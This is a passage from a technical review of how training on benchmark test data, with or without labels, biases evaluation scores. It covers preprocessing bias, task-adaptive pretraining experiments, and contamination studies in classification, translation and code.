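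Noise in the labels can reverse the sign. If they have noise variance σ², the items still fare differently only when a category has a single training label. For the test item, the model repeats that label, and its expected squared error is 2σ². For the new item it predicts 0, with an expected squared error of σ² + 1. The bias is therefore

bias = (σ² − 1)(n/C)(1 − 1/C)ⁿ

The measured error is too low when σ² is less than 1. It is too high when σ² is greater than 1, where a single label is so unreliable that predicting 0 is better. Moscovich and Rosset also simulated a cutoff of four occurrences. Whether the measured error was too low or too high again depended on the noise, and also on the number of test items. An analyst with only the inputs can't know how noisy the labels are.

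### Transformations that make a score too low

Moscovich and Rosset's main example follows the textbook's suggestion. They generated data with 100 or 1,000 features, a few of which had larger values and so more influence on the label. They kept the features that varied most across the training and test inputs combined, then fitted a linear regression to the training items. In these simulations, the error was larger on the test items than on new items, so using the test inputs to choose features made the model seem worse than it was.

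To explain this, they analysed a simpler version with one test item, no noise and p independent features of variance 1, where the analyst keeps only the feature with the largest sum of squares. Let x be the test item's value for that feature. Then

bias = E[((p − 1) · ρ² · r − 1) · (x² − 1)]

where ρ is the normalised correlation between the chosen feature and another one in the training data, and r is the other feature's sum of squares divided by that of the chosen one. For a new item, x² would average 1. For the test item, it averages more than 1, because a large value there helps a feature to be chosen.

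This has two opposite effects on the test item's error. The regression wrongly attributes some of the influence of the p − 1 dropped features to the chosen one. The resulting coefficient error is multiplied by x, so it increases the test item's error more when x is large. But the dropped features tend to have small values for the test item, so omitting them leaves less of its label unexplained. In the formula, the first effect is roughly (p − 1)/n and the second is the −1.

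With many more features than training items, the first effect is larger. For a fixed n, the bias grows like p/n as p increases. The error also grows with p, so the bias approaches 1/n of the total error, or about 10% with ten training items. With p fixed, the bias goes to zero as n increases. The formula also implies that the second effect is larger once n is much larger than p, so the test error becomes slightly too low before the bias disappears.

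A score that is too low can still lead an analyst to reject the better model. In one simulation with 100 features and 20 to 25 training items, the regression had a higher error on the test items than a model that always predicts 0, but a lower error on new items. Moscovich and Rosset also found a gap between test and true error in samples from a real dataset about superconductors.

Rescaling can have a similar effect. The Lasso is a form of linear regression whose penalty shrinks all the coefficients and sets some to zero. Analysts usually divide each feature by its standard deviation first, so that the penalty treats all features alike. If they include the test inputs when calculating the standard deviation, a test item with an extreme value for some feature raises that feature's standard deviation. This makes the rescaled feature smaller, so the penalty shrinks its effect more. The model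 then underestimates the feature's influence on the test item for which it matters most.

Moscovich and Rosset proved that the test error is always too high on average for a simplified Lasso that handles each feature separately, on data without noise. Simulations of the real Lasso with five features agreed. With 10,000 features, the test error was no longer consistently higher, because chance correlations between features meant that the simplified version predicted the real Lasso's behavior poorly. They also report that rescaling with the test inputs leads to slightly worse choices between models.

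### When only the seen inputs survive

In all these examples, the bias disappears as the training set grows and everything else stays the same. Moscovich and Rosset constructed a transformation to show that it doesn't always disappear. The transformation leaves every training and test input unchanged and replaces any other input with a fixed value, such as 0.

Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label always equals the input. A linear regression can learn this rule from two training items, and it then predicts every test label exactly. For any new item, the model receives 0 instead of the real input and predicts 0, so its expected squared error is 1. Even with a million training items, the test error would still be 0 and the true error would still be 1.

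Nobody would use such a transformation on purpose, and Moscovich and Rosset call it pathological. But its existence means no general theorem can guarantee a small bias for every method that ignores the labels, however large the dataset. Any guarantee must depend on how the method treats inputs it was fitted on.

### What the argument proves

The conditional-independence argument proves that a model can't learn the chance part of the test labels from the inputs. This holds for any model, any amount of training and any size of test set, provided that the items are independent and no information about the labels reaches the model in another way. If the labels are pure chance, the test score has no optimistic bias.

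For other labels, an exact expression shows what remains. A test item and a new item come from the same distribution, so they can swap places in the calculation without changing any average. Instead of comparing two different items, we can then compare the same item under two conditions:

optimistic bias = expected accuracy on an item when its own input was in the training data − expected accuracy on that item when another input from the same source took its place

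The bias is therefore the average effect that training on an input has on the model's answer to that same input. Learning about film reviews in general doesn't add to the bias, because the model would have learned the same from another review.

The expression also shows when the bias is small. If swapping one test input for another never changes the model's expected accuracy on any item by more than γ, the bias can't exceed γ in either direction. Ordinary rescaling meets this condition when there are many items and the learning method is not too sensitive, because the standard deviation converges and no single input affects it much. Moscovich and Rosset suggest proving the general result this way, for a transformation that converges to a fixed limit and a learning method that small changes in the data barely affect. The artificial transformation fails the condition because the model's answer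 to an input depends on whether that input was in the data.

The expression does not determine the sign. In the rare-category example, an item's presence makes the model rely on a single label, which helps if the label is accurate and hurts if it is noisy. In the feature-selection example, it makes the analyst choose a feature with a large value for that item, which helps or hurts depending on how many features and training items there are. Predicting the sign requires knowing how the labels depend on the inputs, how noisy the labels are, and how the learning method responds to both.

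A large language model is harder to analyse than any of these regressions. One unlabelled sentence is a tiny part of its training data, which suggests a small γ, but γ could be larger because such models can memorise individual texts. The gains Bordt and colleagues measured rule out a small γ for labelled items repeated a few times, but we cannot infer from them how much the questions alone contributed.

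## Pretraining on unlabelled test text in text classification

Dubey measured how much training on unlabelled test texts changes a language model's accuracy on those texts. On the study's code page, kddubey's *Is pretraining on test set texts (without labels) ok?*, he presents the question as a dispute between two entrants to a new benchmark. Alice takes the lead, then Bob narrowly beats her with a model he pretrained on the unlabelled test text. Alice objects that he would have scored lower if he had used text independent of the test. Bob replies that his score is valid because he never used the test labels.

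### Task-adaptive pretraining

Bob used task-adaptive pretraining, in which a developer trains a pretrained model further on unlabelled text from the task before fine-tuning it on labelled examples. The extra training uses the same objective as the original pretraining.

Gururangan and colleagues continued pretraining RoBERTa on the training text of each of eight classification tasks, without the labels. They made 100 passes through the text, masking different words each time. Scores rose on all eight tasks, by 0.5 to 4.4 points. Pretraining on more text from the same source helped more. With only 500 labelled sentences from RCT, a task about medical abstracts, pretraining on those 500 sentences raised the score from 79.3 to 79.8, while pretraining on about 180,000 unlabelled RCT sentences raised it to 83.4.

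An entrant with few labelled examples therefore has good reason to look for more unlabelled text, and the benchmark's test file is an obvious source.

### Three scores on the same test texts

For each run, Dubey drew three separate samples from a labelled dataset: *n* test texts, *n* other texts whose labels he ignored, and *m* labelled training examples. He then made three models from the same pretrained model. One had no extra pretraining, one trained further on the *n* other texts, and one trained further on the *n* test texts without their labels. He fine-tuned all three on the same *m* labelled examples and scored them on the same test texts. Two differences between the scores matter:

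adaptation gain = expected score with independent text − expected score with no extra pretraining

optimistic bias = expected score with test text − expected score with independent text

The second line measures optimistic bias as defined earlier, because the test texts and the independent texts are drawn from the same dataset by the same random procedure, which makes them interchangeable. Both models were pretrained on the same amount of text from the same source, so the adaptation gain cancels out.

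The model without extra pretraining is used to check that the extra pretraining had an effect. If a developer pretrains too briefly or changes the parameters too little, the other two models will score the same whether or not pretraining on test text inflates scores. A clear gain over the model without extra pretraining rules out this explanation for equal scores.

Gururangan and colleagues pretrained on the text of the labelled training examples. Dubey left this text out because pretraining both models on it would have made them more alike, and he wanted any gap between them to be as large as possible.

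Dubey used 25 public English datasets with 2 to 18 classes. The tasks include sorting news articles by topic, finding spam among emails, detecting hate speech in tweets, and judging sentences from film reviews. He cut long texts to 256 tokens and chose tasks on which he expected the models to do better than guessing. He trained BERT on the unlabelled text for two passes and the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for one. He varied the number of unlabelled texts (50, 100, 200 or 500) and the number of labelled examples (50, as in RAFT, or 100). He repeated each combination with new samples, 100 times for 50 or 100 unlabelled texts, 50 times for 200 and 20 times for 500. In total, he evaluated 81,000 models after 135,000 training runs.

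### A clear gain and no consistent bias

The table gives average differences in percentage points over all 25 tasks and all repetitions:

| Labelled examples | Unlabelled texts | BERT: adaptation gain | BERT: optimistic bias | GPT-2: adaptation gain | GPT-2: optimistic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 4.1 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.9 | 0.18 | 4.1 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 200 | 3.9 | −0.39 | 4.4 | −0.05 |
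| 50 | 500 | 3.5 | 0.48 | 4.6 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 50 | 6.2 | −0.08 | 2.2 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 100 | 6.1 | −0.37 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.1 | 0.33 | 6.3 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 500 | 6.1 | −0.16 | 3.9 | −0.21 |

Extra pretraining helped in all 16 settings, by 2.2 to 6.3 points and by 4.4 points on average. The bias averaged 0.01 points. It was positive in seven settings and negative in nine, and never reached half a point in either direction.

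To judge how far these averages might be off, Dubey fitted a statistical model to the number of correct answers:

log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + language model + task + sample + task-specific effect + β · x

For the bias, x is 1 if the language model was pretrained on the test text and 0 if it was pretrained on independent text, so β is the average effect of pretraining on the test text. The other terms account for differences in difficulty between tasks and between samples from the same task, and the task-specific effect allows the test text to help on some tasks and hurt on others. In this analysis, the adaptation gain was significant in every setting, while the estimated bias stayed close to zero.

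An average can still hide a bias that exists only in some tasks. Dubey suggests that the bias might depend on whether the label shapes the text, as when an angry person writes an angry message, or people read the text and then decide on its label. Earlier research had found that the benefit of task-adaptive pretraining depends on this direction of cause and effect.

The results for individual tasks do not show such a pattern, although Dubey did not sort the tasks by causal direction. Averaged over the settings and both models, the bias was positive for 12 tasks and negative for 13, and less than one point for all of them. The adaptation gain was positive for 23 tasks. No task had a significant positive bias in any setting after correction for the number of tests.

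Dubey also looked for the worst cases, tasks with an estimated bias of at least three points in any setting. All of these biases appeared with BERT, whose results varied more from run to run. Two of the tasks showed a bias with both 50 and 100 labelled examples, but only at one number of unlabelled texts, and neither showed it with GPT-2. With 400 combinations of task and setting, chance will produce a few results like these.

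Moscovich and Rosset found that the bias from preprocessing usually shrinks as the data grow. Dubey saw no such trend between 50 and 500 texts, but there was little room for one because there was no clear bias at 50.

### Overtraining and prompting

More training on labelled test items raises the test score. Dubey tested whether this also holds without labels by training GPT-2 on the unlabelled text for two passes instead of one. The pretraining loss fell by a further 20% on average, but classification got worse and the adaptation gain became negative. The optimistic bias stayed around zero because overtraining on the test texts hurt classification as much as overtraining on independent texts.

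Fine-tuning might also hide an effect that shows up in direct prompting, and Dodge and colleagues had warned about few-shot and zero-shot tests in particular. Dubey therefore repeated the experiment with the language model Mistral 7B and no labelled examples. He turned each text into a prompt with instructions and the names of the possible classes. A prompt for a news item lists "World", "Sports", "Business" and "Sci/Tech" and ends where the answer should begin. The model trained on 100 such prompts without answers, taken either from the test set or from independent text, and then answered the test prompts. Dubey used QLoRA, which needs fewer computing resources than training the whole model. He kept the roughly 7 billion original parameters fixed and trained about 42 million added ones.

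Pretraining on prompts raised accuracy, but pretraining on test prompts raised it no more than pretraining on independent ones. Over 20 repetitions per task, the bias was again positive for 12 tasks and negative for 13. The p-values for a positive bias were above 0.5 for all 25 tasks. Mistral's developers have not published its training data, so it may already have been trained on some of these datasets, which could have reduced both the gain and the bias.

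In all these experiments, the models read each text separately, with short texts padded to the required length. Developers of large models usually pack many texts into one long sequence instead. The model can then use earlier texts to predict later ones, which gives it more ways to fit the unlabelled data. Dubey repeated the Mistral experiment with eight texts packed into each sequence and again found an adaptation gain but no bias.

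### One sample per task gives a misleading answer half the time

Few researchers can train thousands of models, and a benchmark usually has one training set and one test set. To see what researchers would have concluded under these limits, Dubey took his results for 100 labelled examples and 500 unlabelled texts, randomly kept one of the 20 repetitions for each task, and refitted the statistical model. He did this 500 times.

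In 47% of these reanalyses, β was above 0.04 or below −0.04 and its 89% credible interval excluded zero. Nearly half of the researchers with such data would have concluded that pretraining on test text raises or lowers the score, although the full data show neither. A β of 0.04 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.04, which is more than the typical ratio of 1.03 between neighbouring entries on the RAFT leaderboard. For a model with 70% accuracy, this is a difference of about 0.8 percentage points. With Mistral 7B, β was above 0.08 or below −0.08 in half of the reanalyses.

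These false effects occur because a test set of 500 texts measures the accuracy of one trained model, while the accuracy of the training method also depends on the training sample and on chance. Both models are fine-tuned on the same labelled examples, but each starts with different random values in its classification layer. With so few examples, these differences can have a large effect on the result. If each task is run only once, this variation can easily look like an effect of the test text.

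Another check supports this explanation. If certain samples favoured pretraining on the test text, BERT and GPT-2 should both have benefited on the same ones. But Dubey found that their biases were no more correlated than when he paired the samples at random. He recommends that few-shot benchmarks include several independent training samples.

### How far the result extends

The experiments covered only classification of single short texts, so they don't show what happens when the answer is a summary, a translation or a program. Dubey also notes that other classification tasks might have a bias that these 25 tasks did not.

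No model made more than two passes through the test text, whereas popular test items can occur many times in a web corpus. But the extra pretraining used only test texts, and fine-tuning followed immediately or not at all, which makes memorisation easier than in ordinary pretraining. The result is therefore reassuring about a few stray copies on the web, but it is weaker evidence about hundreds of copies. Dubey did not add test texts to a model's initial pretraining. Larger models might also behave differently, since they memorised labelled items from fewer copies in the experiments by Bordt and colleagues.

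Dubey did not test labelled contamination at the same exposure. If he had also pretrained models on the test texts with their labels and found a clear bias, he could have attributed the difference to the labels. Without that comparison, he cannot rule out that one or two passes are too few for either kind of contamination to matter.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They further pretrained GPT-2 Large on either summarisation test items or other items from the same datasets, with reference summaries in both cases, and then fine-tuned both versions on a separate training set. The two versions mostly scored about the same. Even labelled contamination caused no clear bias in this setting, although with only three runs per condition they could have missed a small one. They define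 contamination as leaked information about the correct answers, so they exclude unlabelled test inputs. They expect such inputs to improve scores in the same way as unlabelled training text does, which matches Dubey's findings.

Dubey did not test pseudo-labelling either. In Pattern-Exploiting Training, for instance, several fine-tuned models predict the labels of unlabelled texts, and a final classifier trains on those predictions. If the unlabelled texts are the test set, the classifier trains on test inputs with guessed labels, which uses the inputs more directly than predicting their words does. Dubey also did not test the effect of developers reading the test texts and adjusting their methods to suit them.

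No direct replication or published reply seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) examines a related question for tabular data. It separates preprocessing that uses only the test inputs, such as rescaling, from steps that also use the test labels, but it leaves out contamination in pretraining. It also measures inflation by comparing a pipeline that used test data with one that did not, so any gain from adaptation counts as inflation.

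### Why Bob's lead may still be misleading

Dubey's results support Bob against Alice's objection, because pretraining on independent text would probably have given him the same score. But they also suggest that, if Alice did no extra pretraining, Bob's lead may come from adapting his model this way, which she could have done too.

This can greatly change a method's rank on a leaderboard. If a method with 70% accuracy gained 4.4 points, the average in Dubey's main experiment, it would move up about seven places on a leaderboard where neighbouring entries differ by an odds ratio of 1.03, as found on RAFT. The higher score is a correct estimate of how well the adapted model does on fresh text from the benchmark, but it doesn't show that Bob started with a better model or has a better way of learning from 50 labelled examples.

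Dubey makes a similar point about large language models. Suppose one model has pretrained on a benchmark's unlabelled text and scores higher than another that has not. If this pretraining helps only with text from that benchmark, the ranking will mislead anyone who uses it to judge how useful the models will be elsewhere. Dubey concludes that it still matters whether a model has seen the test text.

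The share of the gain that carries over to other tasks varies. Gururangan and colleagues adapted RoBERTa to the text of one computer-science task and then fine-tuned it for another. Nearly all of the gain carried over to SciERC, which concerns relations between scientific terms. The score was 77.3 without adaptation, 79.3 after adaptation to SciERC's own text, and 79.1 after adaptation to text from ACL-ARC, a task about why papers cite each other. Less of the gain carried over to ACL-ARC, where scores were 63.0 without adaptation, 67.4 with its own text and 64.1 with SciERC text, although these varied by several points between runs. On the biomedical tasks, adapting to another task's text brought no benefit.

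Differences in preparation can also distort comparisons between released models. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 pretrained models. Models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, than older models pretrained with the same computing power. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same large collections of multiple-choice questions and maths problems, the gap shrank to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant.

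They also reproduced the gap deliberately. Older models fine-tuned on the same data scored 8.6 points higher than their unmodified versions on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. After both groups received the same further fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark. Because the fine-tuning data included answers, these figures do not measure how far unlabelled text alone could distort a ranking. They do show that large differences between models can come from unequal training on a type of task, without the models memorising test items.

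Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend giving all models the same task-specific training before every benchmark comparison. This requires suitable training data, which may not exist. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that MMLU's official training data consist mainly of reading comprehension, while its test covers general knowledge. On reasoning tasks, a model's score can vary greatly with the training set it receives, so the paper proposes a form of reinforcement learning that needs no training set. For a benchmark like RAFT, the organisers could more simply give every entrant the same unlabelled text from outside the test set and require them to report whether they used it.

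## Inputs alone, answers alone and matched pairs compared

Other researchers have compared test inputs with and without their labels, which Dubey's experiments did not do. Some have also tested answers alone, or inputs and answers stored separately.

### GPT-2 pretrained on test items

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of general text. They made a clean version, a version with the test inputs added to the corpus, and a version in which each test input came with the test prompt and the correct answer. They trained each version with three random seeds and tested it without fine-tuning:

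| Test | Clean control | Inputs only | Inputs, prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, questions about a passage (F1) | 9.07 | 9.78 | 11.45 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 16.4 | 17.9 | 19.5 |
| SST-2, film reviews (accuracy) | 48.3 | 54.9 | 51.0 |
| MMLU, exam questions (accuracy) | 22.9 | 23.0 | 23.1 |

F1 and ROUGE-L measure how much wording a model's output shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

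On SQuAD and the news summaries, the inputs helped a little and the answers helped more. On SST-2, the inputs alone helped more than the inputs with answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that classification depends mainly on understanding the text, so prompts and labels may only have added noise.

But the SST-2 models may not have been recognising sentiment. Jiang and colleagues tested them on the 67,349 sentences of the training file, of which 37,569 are positive. A model would score 55.8% on these by always answering "positive", more than any of the three versions averaged, and 44.2% by always answering "negative". The appendix lists scores for ten prompts, and the clean model gets between 43.0% and 44.5% with every one, about what it would get by answering "negative" nearly every time. Such a model could gain more than 11 points by switching to "positive", without learning anything about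 reviews. The prompt scores also average 49.8% for inputs only and 52.0% for inputs with answers, which reverses the order in the main results. The SST-2 result is therefore poor evidence that inputs alone raise scores more than inputs with answers.

The MMLU scores are no more useful. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and all three versions scored less than that.

That leaves SQuAD and the summaries, which have two further problems. First, the labelled version differs from the unlabelled one in its prompts as well as its answers. Second, a small model that has seen thousands of SQuAD prompts, each followed by a short answer, may learn to reply with a short answer, which would also help on new questions. This matters because the model can barely do the task. OpenAI's original GPT-2 of the same size scores 15.1 on SQuAD, well above even the contaminated version.

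The other problem is that Jiang and colleagues compared the contaminated models only with a clean control, which leaves adaptation gain and optimistic bias mixed together. To separate the two, they would have needed a model trained on an equal amount of similar text from outside the test, such as other SQuAD passages. Dubey had such a model for classification, and the whole difference was adaptation gain. The gains of 0.7 on SQuAD and 1.5 on the summaries could also be adaptation gain. The summary task's inputs are more than 11,000 news articles, and training on them raised an automatic rating of fluency from 0.75 to 0.82, while the ratings for coherence and relevance fell slightly. A model could learn to write more fluent news prose from any set of news articles.

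Jiang and colleagues also varied the number of copies from 0 to 20. On SQuAD, SST-2 and MMLU, scores rose at first, began to fall at around 10 copies, and in some cases were below the clean control at 20. For the summaries, ROUGE scores kept rising, but quality ratings rose and then fell. But on AG News, a news-classification task, contamination hardly helped, and the lowest score came at three copies, possibly because the original corpus already included AG News.

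The fall in scores after 10 copies is probably not a general effect. The SST-2 and MMLU models scored close to chance throughout, so their scores could drift for many reasons. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a model of the same size did far better on labelled questions it had seen 144 times than on those it had seen 12 times. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the point at which scores start to fall depends on the size of the model and the corpus, but they did not test this. Their one larger model, with 774 million parameters, saw labelled items 60 times and did slightly better than its clean control on both summaries and MMLU. They did not train a version of it on inputs alone.

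### A control trained on similar items

Palavalli and colleagues included the kind of control that Jiang and colleagues lacked, but only for contamination with answers. They pretrained GPT-2 Large further on either test items or similar items before fine-tuning it.

They also wanted to know whether the form of contamination matters. Their taxonomy distinguishes changes to the dataset, such as leaking only some items or scattering them among other documents, from changes to each item, such as removing part of it, replacing the answer with a model's answer, or adding irrelevant material. For most of these forms, they trained one model on altered test items and another on similar items altered the same way.

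The two usually scored about the same on summarisation, but the results for question answering varied more. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, averaged over three training runs. CBT is a multiple-choice test based on children's books.

| Extra pretraining data | SQuAD: test items | SQuAD: similar items | CBT: test items | CBT: similar items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
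| Complete items | 53.4 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 44.2 |
| Items without the passage | 38.8 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
| Items with answers from GPT-3.5 | 52.7 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 49.0 |

Without any extra pretraining, the model scored 41.8 on SQuAD and 19.4 on CBT. Contamination with complete items raised the SQuAD score by 11.6 points over that baseline, and similar items raised it by 10.7. At most about one point of the gain was therefore optimistic bias, which is within the variation between runs. A comparison with the baseline alone would have attributed all 11.6 points to contamination.

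Training on complete test items raised CBT scores by 32.7 points, and training on similar items raised them by 24.8, an apparent bias of 7.9 points. The control, trained on similar items with their true answers, may have scored unusually low, which would inflate this figure. Models trained on similar items with GPT-3.5's answers reached 49.0, almost five points more than the control, even though GPT-3.5 gets only 77% of the questions right. If the control's true level is nearer 49, the bias is about three points.

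The second row is also puzzling. Without the passage, a model can still memorise the answer to each question. Yet on CBT, models trained on these test items scored 5.7 points higher than models trained on similar items, while on SQuAD they scored 5.8 points lower. Differences this large in both directions are another reason for caution about the 7.9 points.

The third row covers pseudo-labels, which here are answers from GPT-3.5. The model answered 75% of the SQuAD questions exactly right, and training on its answers to the test questions gave a score 2.1 points higher than training on its answers to similar questions. For CBT the difference was only 0.6 points. Test inputs with answers from a capable model might therefore inflate a score much as inputs with the official answers do.

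Palavalli and colleagues did not train a model on test inputs alone. They count such training as transductive learning, the established practice of letting a model learn from the unlabelled items it will classify.

### Source, target and matched pairs in translation

Kocyigit and colleagues ran the largest comparison of this kind. They pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens in nine languages, after removing test items that already overlapped with the corpus. They then added test items from WMT'23, the 2023 round of an annual translation competition, in one of three forms: the source sentence alone, the reference translation alone, or both together in the format of the test prompt.

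Each contaminated model started from a checkpoint of the clean one and continued on the same data in the same order, except that test items replaced a few of the original examples. This took less than half the compute of training every model from scratch and left fewer accidental differences that could affect the comparison.

They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the reference. The table gives the average change in BLEU over 13 translation directions, calculated from their published scores, for items added when 90% of training was complete:

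| Copies | 1B: source | 1B: target | 1B: pairs | 8B: source | 8B: target | 8B: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 14.6 |

Even 100 copies of the source sentences had no visible effect, whereas a single copy of the matched pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score by two points. In some directions and conditions, matched pairs added as much as 30 points. These models had enough exposure to memorise something, so too little training on the test items can't explain why the source sentences had no visible effect.

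A matched pair is also a good example of translation, and training on it might make the model better at translating other sentences. To check this, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the same models on WMT'24, the next year's test, which none of them had trained on. If the improvement carries over, the models should gain about as much on WMT'24 as on WMT'23. These are the average gains of the 8-billion-parameter model, after 100 late copies, for four directions with published scores in both years (English to German, Russian and Ukrainian, and Czech to Ukrainian):

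| Added to training | Gain on WMT'23 | Gain on WMT'24 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentences | −0.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Target sentences | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Matched pairs | 16.0 | 2.7 | 13.3 |

The difference is an estimate of optimistic bias. About 2.7 points of the gain from matched pairs are real improvement, and the other 13.3 are specific to the test. In the worst cases the difference reached 26 points. For sources alone, the difference is slightly negative and probably noise.

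WMT'24 is only roughly comparable to WMT'23, because its texts come from a different year and are harder for these models. The clean model scored 31.0 BLEU on English to German in WMT'23 and 24.0 in WMT'24, and a one-point difference does not mean the same thing at different score levels. Some of the 13.3 points could also reflect adaptation to the style of the 2023 texts. But source sentences alone and target sentences alone have that style too, and each added little, so most of the 13.3 points must come from pairing each source with its translation.

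The other limitation is that Kocyigit and colleagues trained each model only once. They note that scores for single translation directions varied between checkpoints. For example, training the 8-billion-parameter model on one copy of the sources late in training lowered its score for English to Russian by 6% and raised its score for English to Czech by 5%. Both changes are probably due to chance. Averages over many directions are more reliable, but a bias of half a point from one-sided contamination could still go unnoticed.

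The effect of matched pairs depended strongly on when they appeared in training. When the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 copies early in the run, its German-to-English score rose to about 70, then fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. The clean model's final score was 34. Later contamination caused a smaller peak but a larger final effect. Spreading the copies from 30% to 90% of the way through training tended to inflate the final score most. This is also the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their data. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* reports a similar peak and decline for maths and programming problems in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a higher peak for programming.

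Adding more copies of the pairs usually inflated scores more. In a few directions, inflation peaked and then declined, as in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

In one case even matched pairs had no effect. Kocyigit and colleagues added test items in Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, three languages they had deliberately left out of the training data. After training on 100 copies of the pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model still scored below 2 BLEU when translating into English. The model may have needed some knowledge of a language before it could connect a sentence in that language with a stored translation.

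### Programming tasks before and after fine-tuning

*Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2026) compares all four kinds of contamination on three programming tasks: translating code between languages, writing code from a description, and describing code in English. It consists of two quite different experiments.

In one, the researchers pretrained two small models, RoBERTa (125 million parameters) and GPT-2 (150 million), for 20 passes through 160,000 Java or 250,000 Python functions, with or without parts of the test set. They then fine-tuned each model for 50 passes through up to 100,000 labelled examples. After fine-tuning, no kind of contamination had a significant effect, not even matched pairs.

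Fine-tuning caused the last result. Before fine-tuning, matched pairs raised GPT-2's score for translating Java into C# from 21.0 to 34.8 on CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU for code. After fine-tuning, the contaminated model scored 30.94 and the clean one 30.88. With only 500 fine-tuning examples, the contaminated model kept its lead for about five passes and then gradually lost it.

This limits what the small models can show about inputs alone. The researchers tested GPT-2 without fine-tuning only for matched pairs. They measured the other kinds of contamination only after fine-tuning, which could hide an effect as large as 14 points, so an effect of inputs alone could also have disappeared.

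The other experiment used two large released models without fine-tuning, LLaMA with 33 billion parameters and StarCoder with 15.5 billion. Since retraining these models was too expensive, the researchers built test sets from the models' known training data. For contamination with inputs alone, they picked 100 Java functions from the training data and translated them into C# by hand, so that the answers were new. For a control, they renamed variables and functions in each item, for example from "fieldName" to "fieldIdentifier", but kept the logic the same. The table gives the difference between the original and renamed items, as a percentage of the score on the renamed ones:

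| Seen in training | Tasks tested | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Code translation, descriptions of code | −3.95% to +3.41% |
| Answers only | Code translation, writing code | −9.19% to +1.29% |
| Both, unpaired | Code translation | −7.60% to +4.65% |
| Matched pairs | Writing code, descriptions of code | +5.62% to +21.82% |

Every difference for matched pairs was statistically significant, and no increase was significant for the other three kinds. The 21.82% gain is small in absolute terms, since StarCoder's CrystalBLEU score for writing Python rose only from 4.72 to 5.75. Its ROUGE-L score for describing Java functions rose more, from 40.4 to 47.9.

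The other three experiments support the conclusion that the gain from matched pairs came from the models having seen them. If the odd new names had made the control items harder, the models should also have done worse on the renamed items in those experiments, and they generally didn't.

The control works less well for inputs alone. A renamed function is nearly the same as the function in the training data, so if training on the original helps a model understand it, that will probably help with the renamed version too. The comparison can detect recall of exact wording, but it could miss a benefit from familiarity with what the code does.

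The significance tests are also less informative than they seem. The researchers ran each model five times on the same 100 items and compared the two sets of five scores, which accounts for randomness in the model's output but not for the choice of items. The paper describes the tests as two-sided, meaning that they should detect a difference in either direction, but the reported p-values look one-sided. In one unpaired comparison, LLaMA scored 24.80 on the original items and 26.54 on the renamed ones, with hardly any variation between runs, and the reported p-value is 1.000. A two-sided test would have given a very small value. Where the paper reports no significant difference, it has therefore shown only that there was none in the direction tested.

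The researchers suggest that their results differ from those of Jiang and colleagues because a Java function looks nothing like its English description, whereas in tasks like SQuAD the input and the answer are both English and share many words. They also object that Jiang and colleagues averaged only three runs and did no significance tests.

### Answers without their inputs

A model that has memorised an answer without its question can use it only if the question later makes the answer's first words likely.

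In the translation experiments, the average effect of target sentences alone on the larger model rose from −0.1 to 0.5 and then 1.1 BLEU points as the number of copies grew. The biggest gain after 100 late copies was 3.4 points, for English to Czech. Kocyigit and colleagues conclude that extra copies of one side make no significant difference, but the steady rise is at least consistent with a small amount of recall. So is the result on WMT'24, where only about a third of the gain carried over in the four directions also tested there.

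Palavalli and colleagues trained models on reference summaries without the articles. These models scored within 0.2 ROUGE-L of models trained on other summaries from the same dataset. On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, both scored around 18, well below the 19.8 of a model with no extra pretraining. Seeing summaries without articles seems to have taught the models a format that did not fit the task. On code, LLaMA and StarCoder usually did slightly worse on programs they had seen than on renamed ones.

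There is stronger evidence that a model can recall an answer from an input it has never seen paired with that answer. FLORES-200 is a translation benchmark that contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Bloomz, a multilingual model with FLORES in its fine-tuning data. Bloomz had BLEU scores between 40 and 90 when translating FLORES sentences into Tamil and several other languages. Its score was close to zero when it translated other English texts into Tamil, so it must have been reproducing FLORES translations from memory. It could do this to some extent even from Ewe and Māori, which it had not been trained on, scoring above 10 for some target languages, higher than a version of Llama used as a control.

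Tan and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on FLORES sentences in English paired with ten other languages, until it had memorised them heavily. They tested it on pairs of languages it had never seen together, such as French and German. BLEU rose in most of these translation directions, by up to 16 points. COMET, an automatic score that compares meaning instead of wording, fell in almost all of them. Tan and colleagues suspect the model recalled some reference translations exactly and translated the remaining sentences worse than before.

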